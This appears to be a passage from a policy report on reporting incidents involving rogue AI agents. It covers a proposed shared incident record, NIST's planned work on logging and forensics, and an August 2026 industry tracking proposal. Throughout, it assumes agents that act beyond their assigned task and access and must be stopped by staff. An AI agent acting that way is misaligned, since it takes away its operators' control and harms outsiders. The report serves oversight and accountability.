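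Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard incident record that countries could exchange even if their AI laws differed. The record would describe the agent's original task and tools, what it did beyond the task, the evidence for this, how staff stopped it, any effects on outsiders and the conditions for restarting it. It would separate the agent's observed behaviour from theories about its intent. A shared format would make cases easier to compare, but a record in that format could still be false, so a suspicious state would need access to the underlying logs.

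NIST plans further work on some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will examine how organisations should log AI activity, preserve forensic evidence and share information about incidents. This work could produce common technical methods, but another country would still have to persuade an American company to open its records.

### The industry proposal of August 2026

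In August, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared mechanism for tracking and reporting rogue agents, according to the blog AI Central. The blog does not explain who would run it, what members would have to report or whether governments could see the reports.

Such a mechanism could help a victim find the right developer more quickly, especially if companies exchanged the addresses, passwords and file names that their agents had used. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by comparing this kind of evidence. But companies cannot bind governments or force operators outside the scheme to report. A member company's government could also order an attack and forbid the company to report it.
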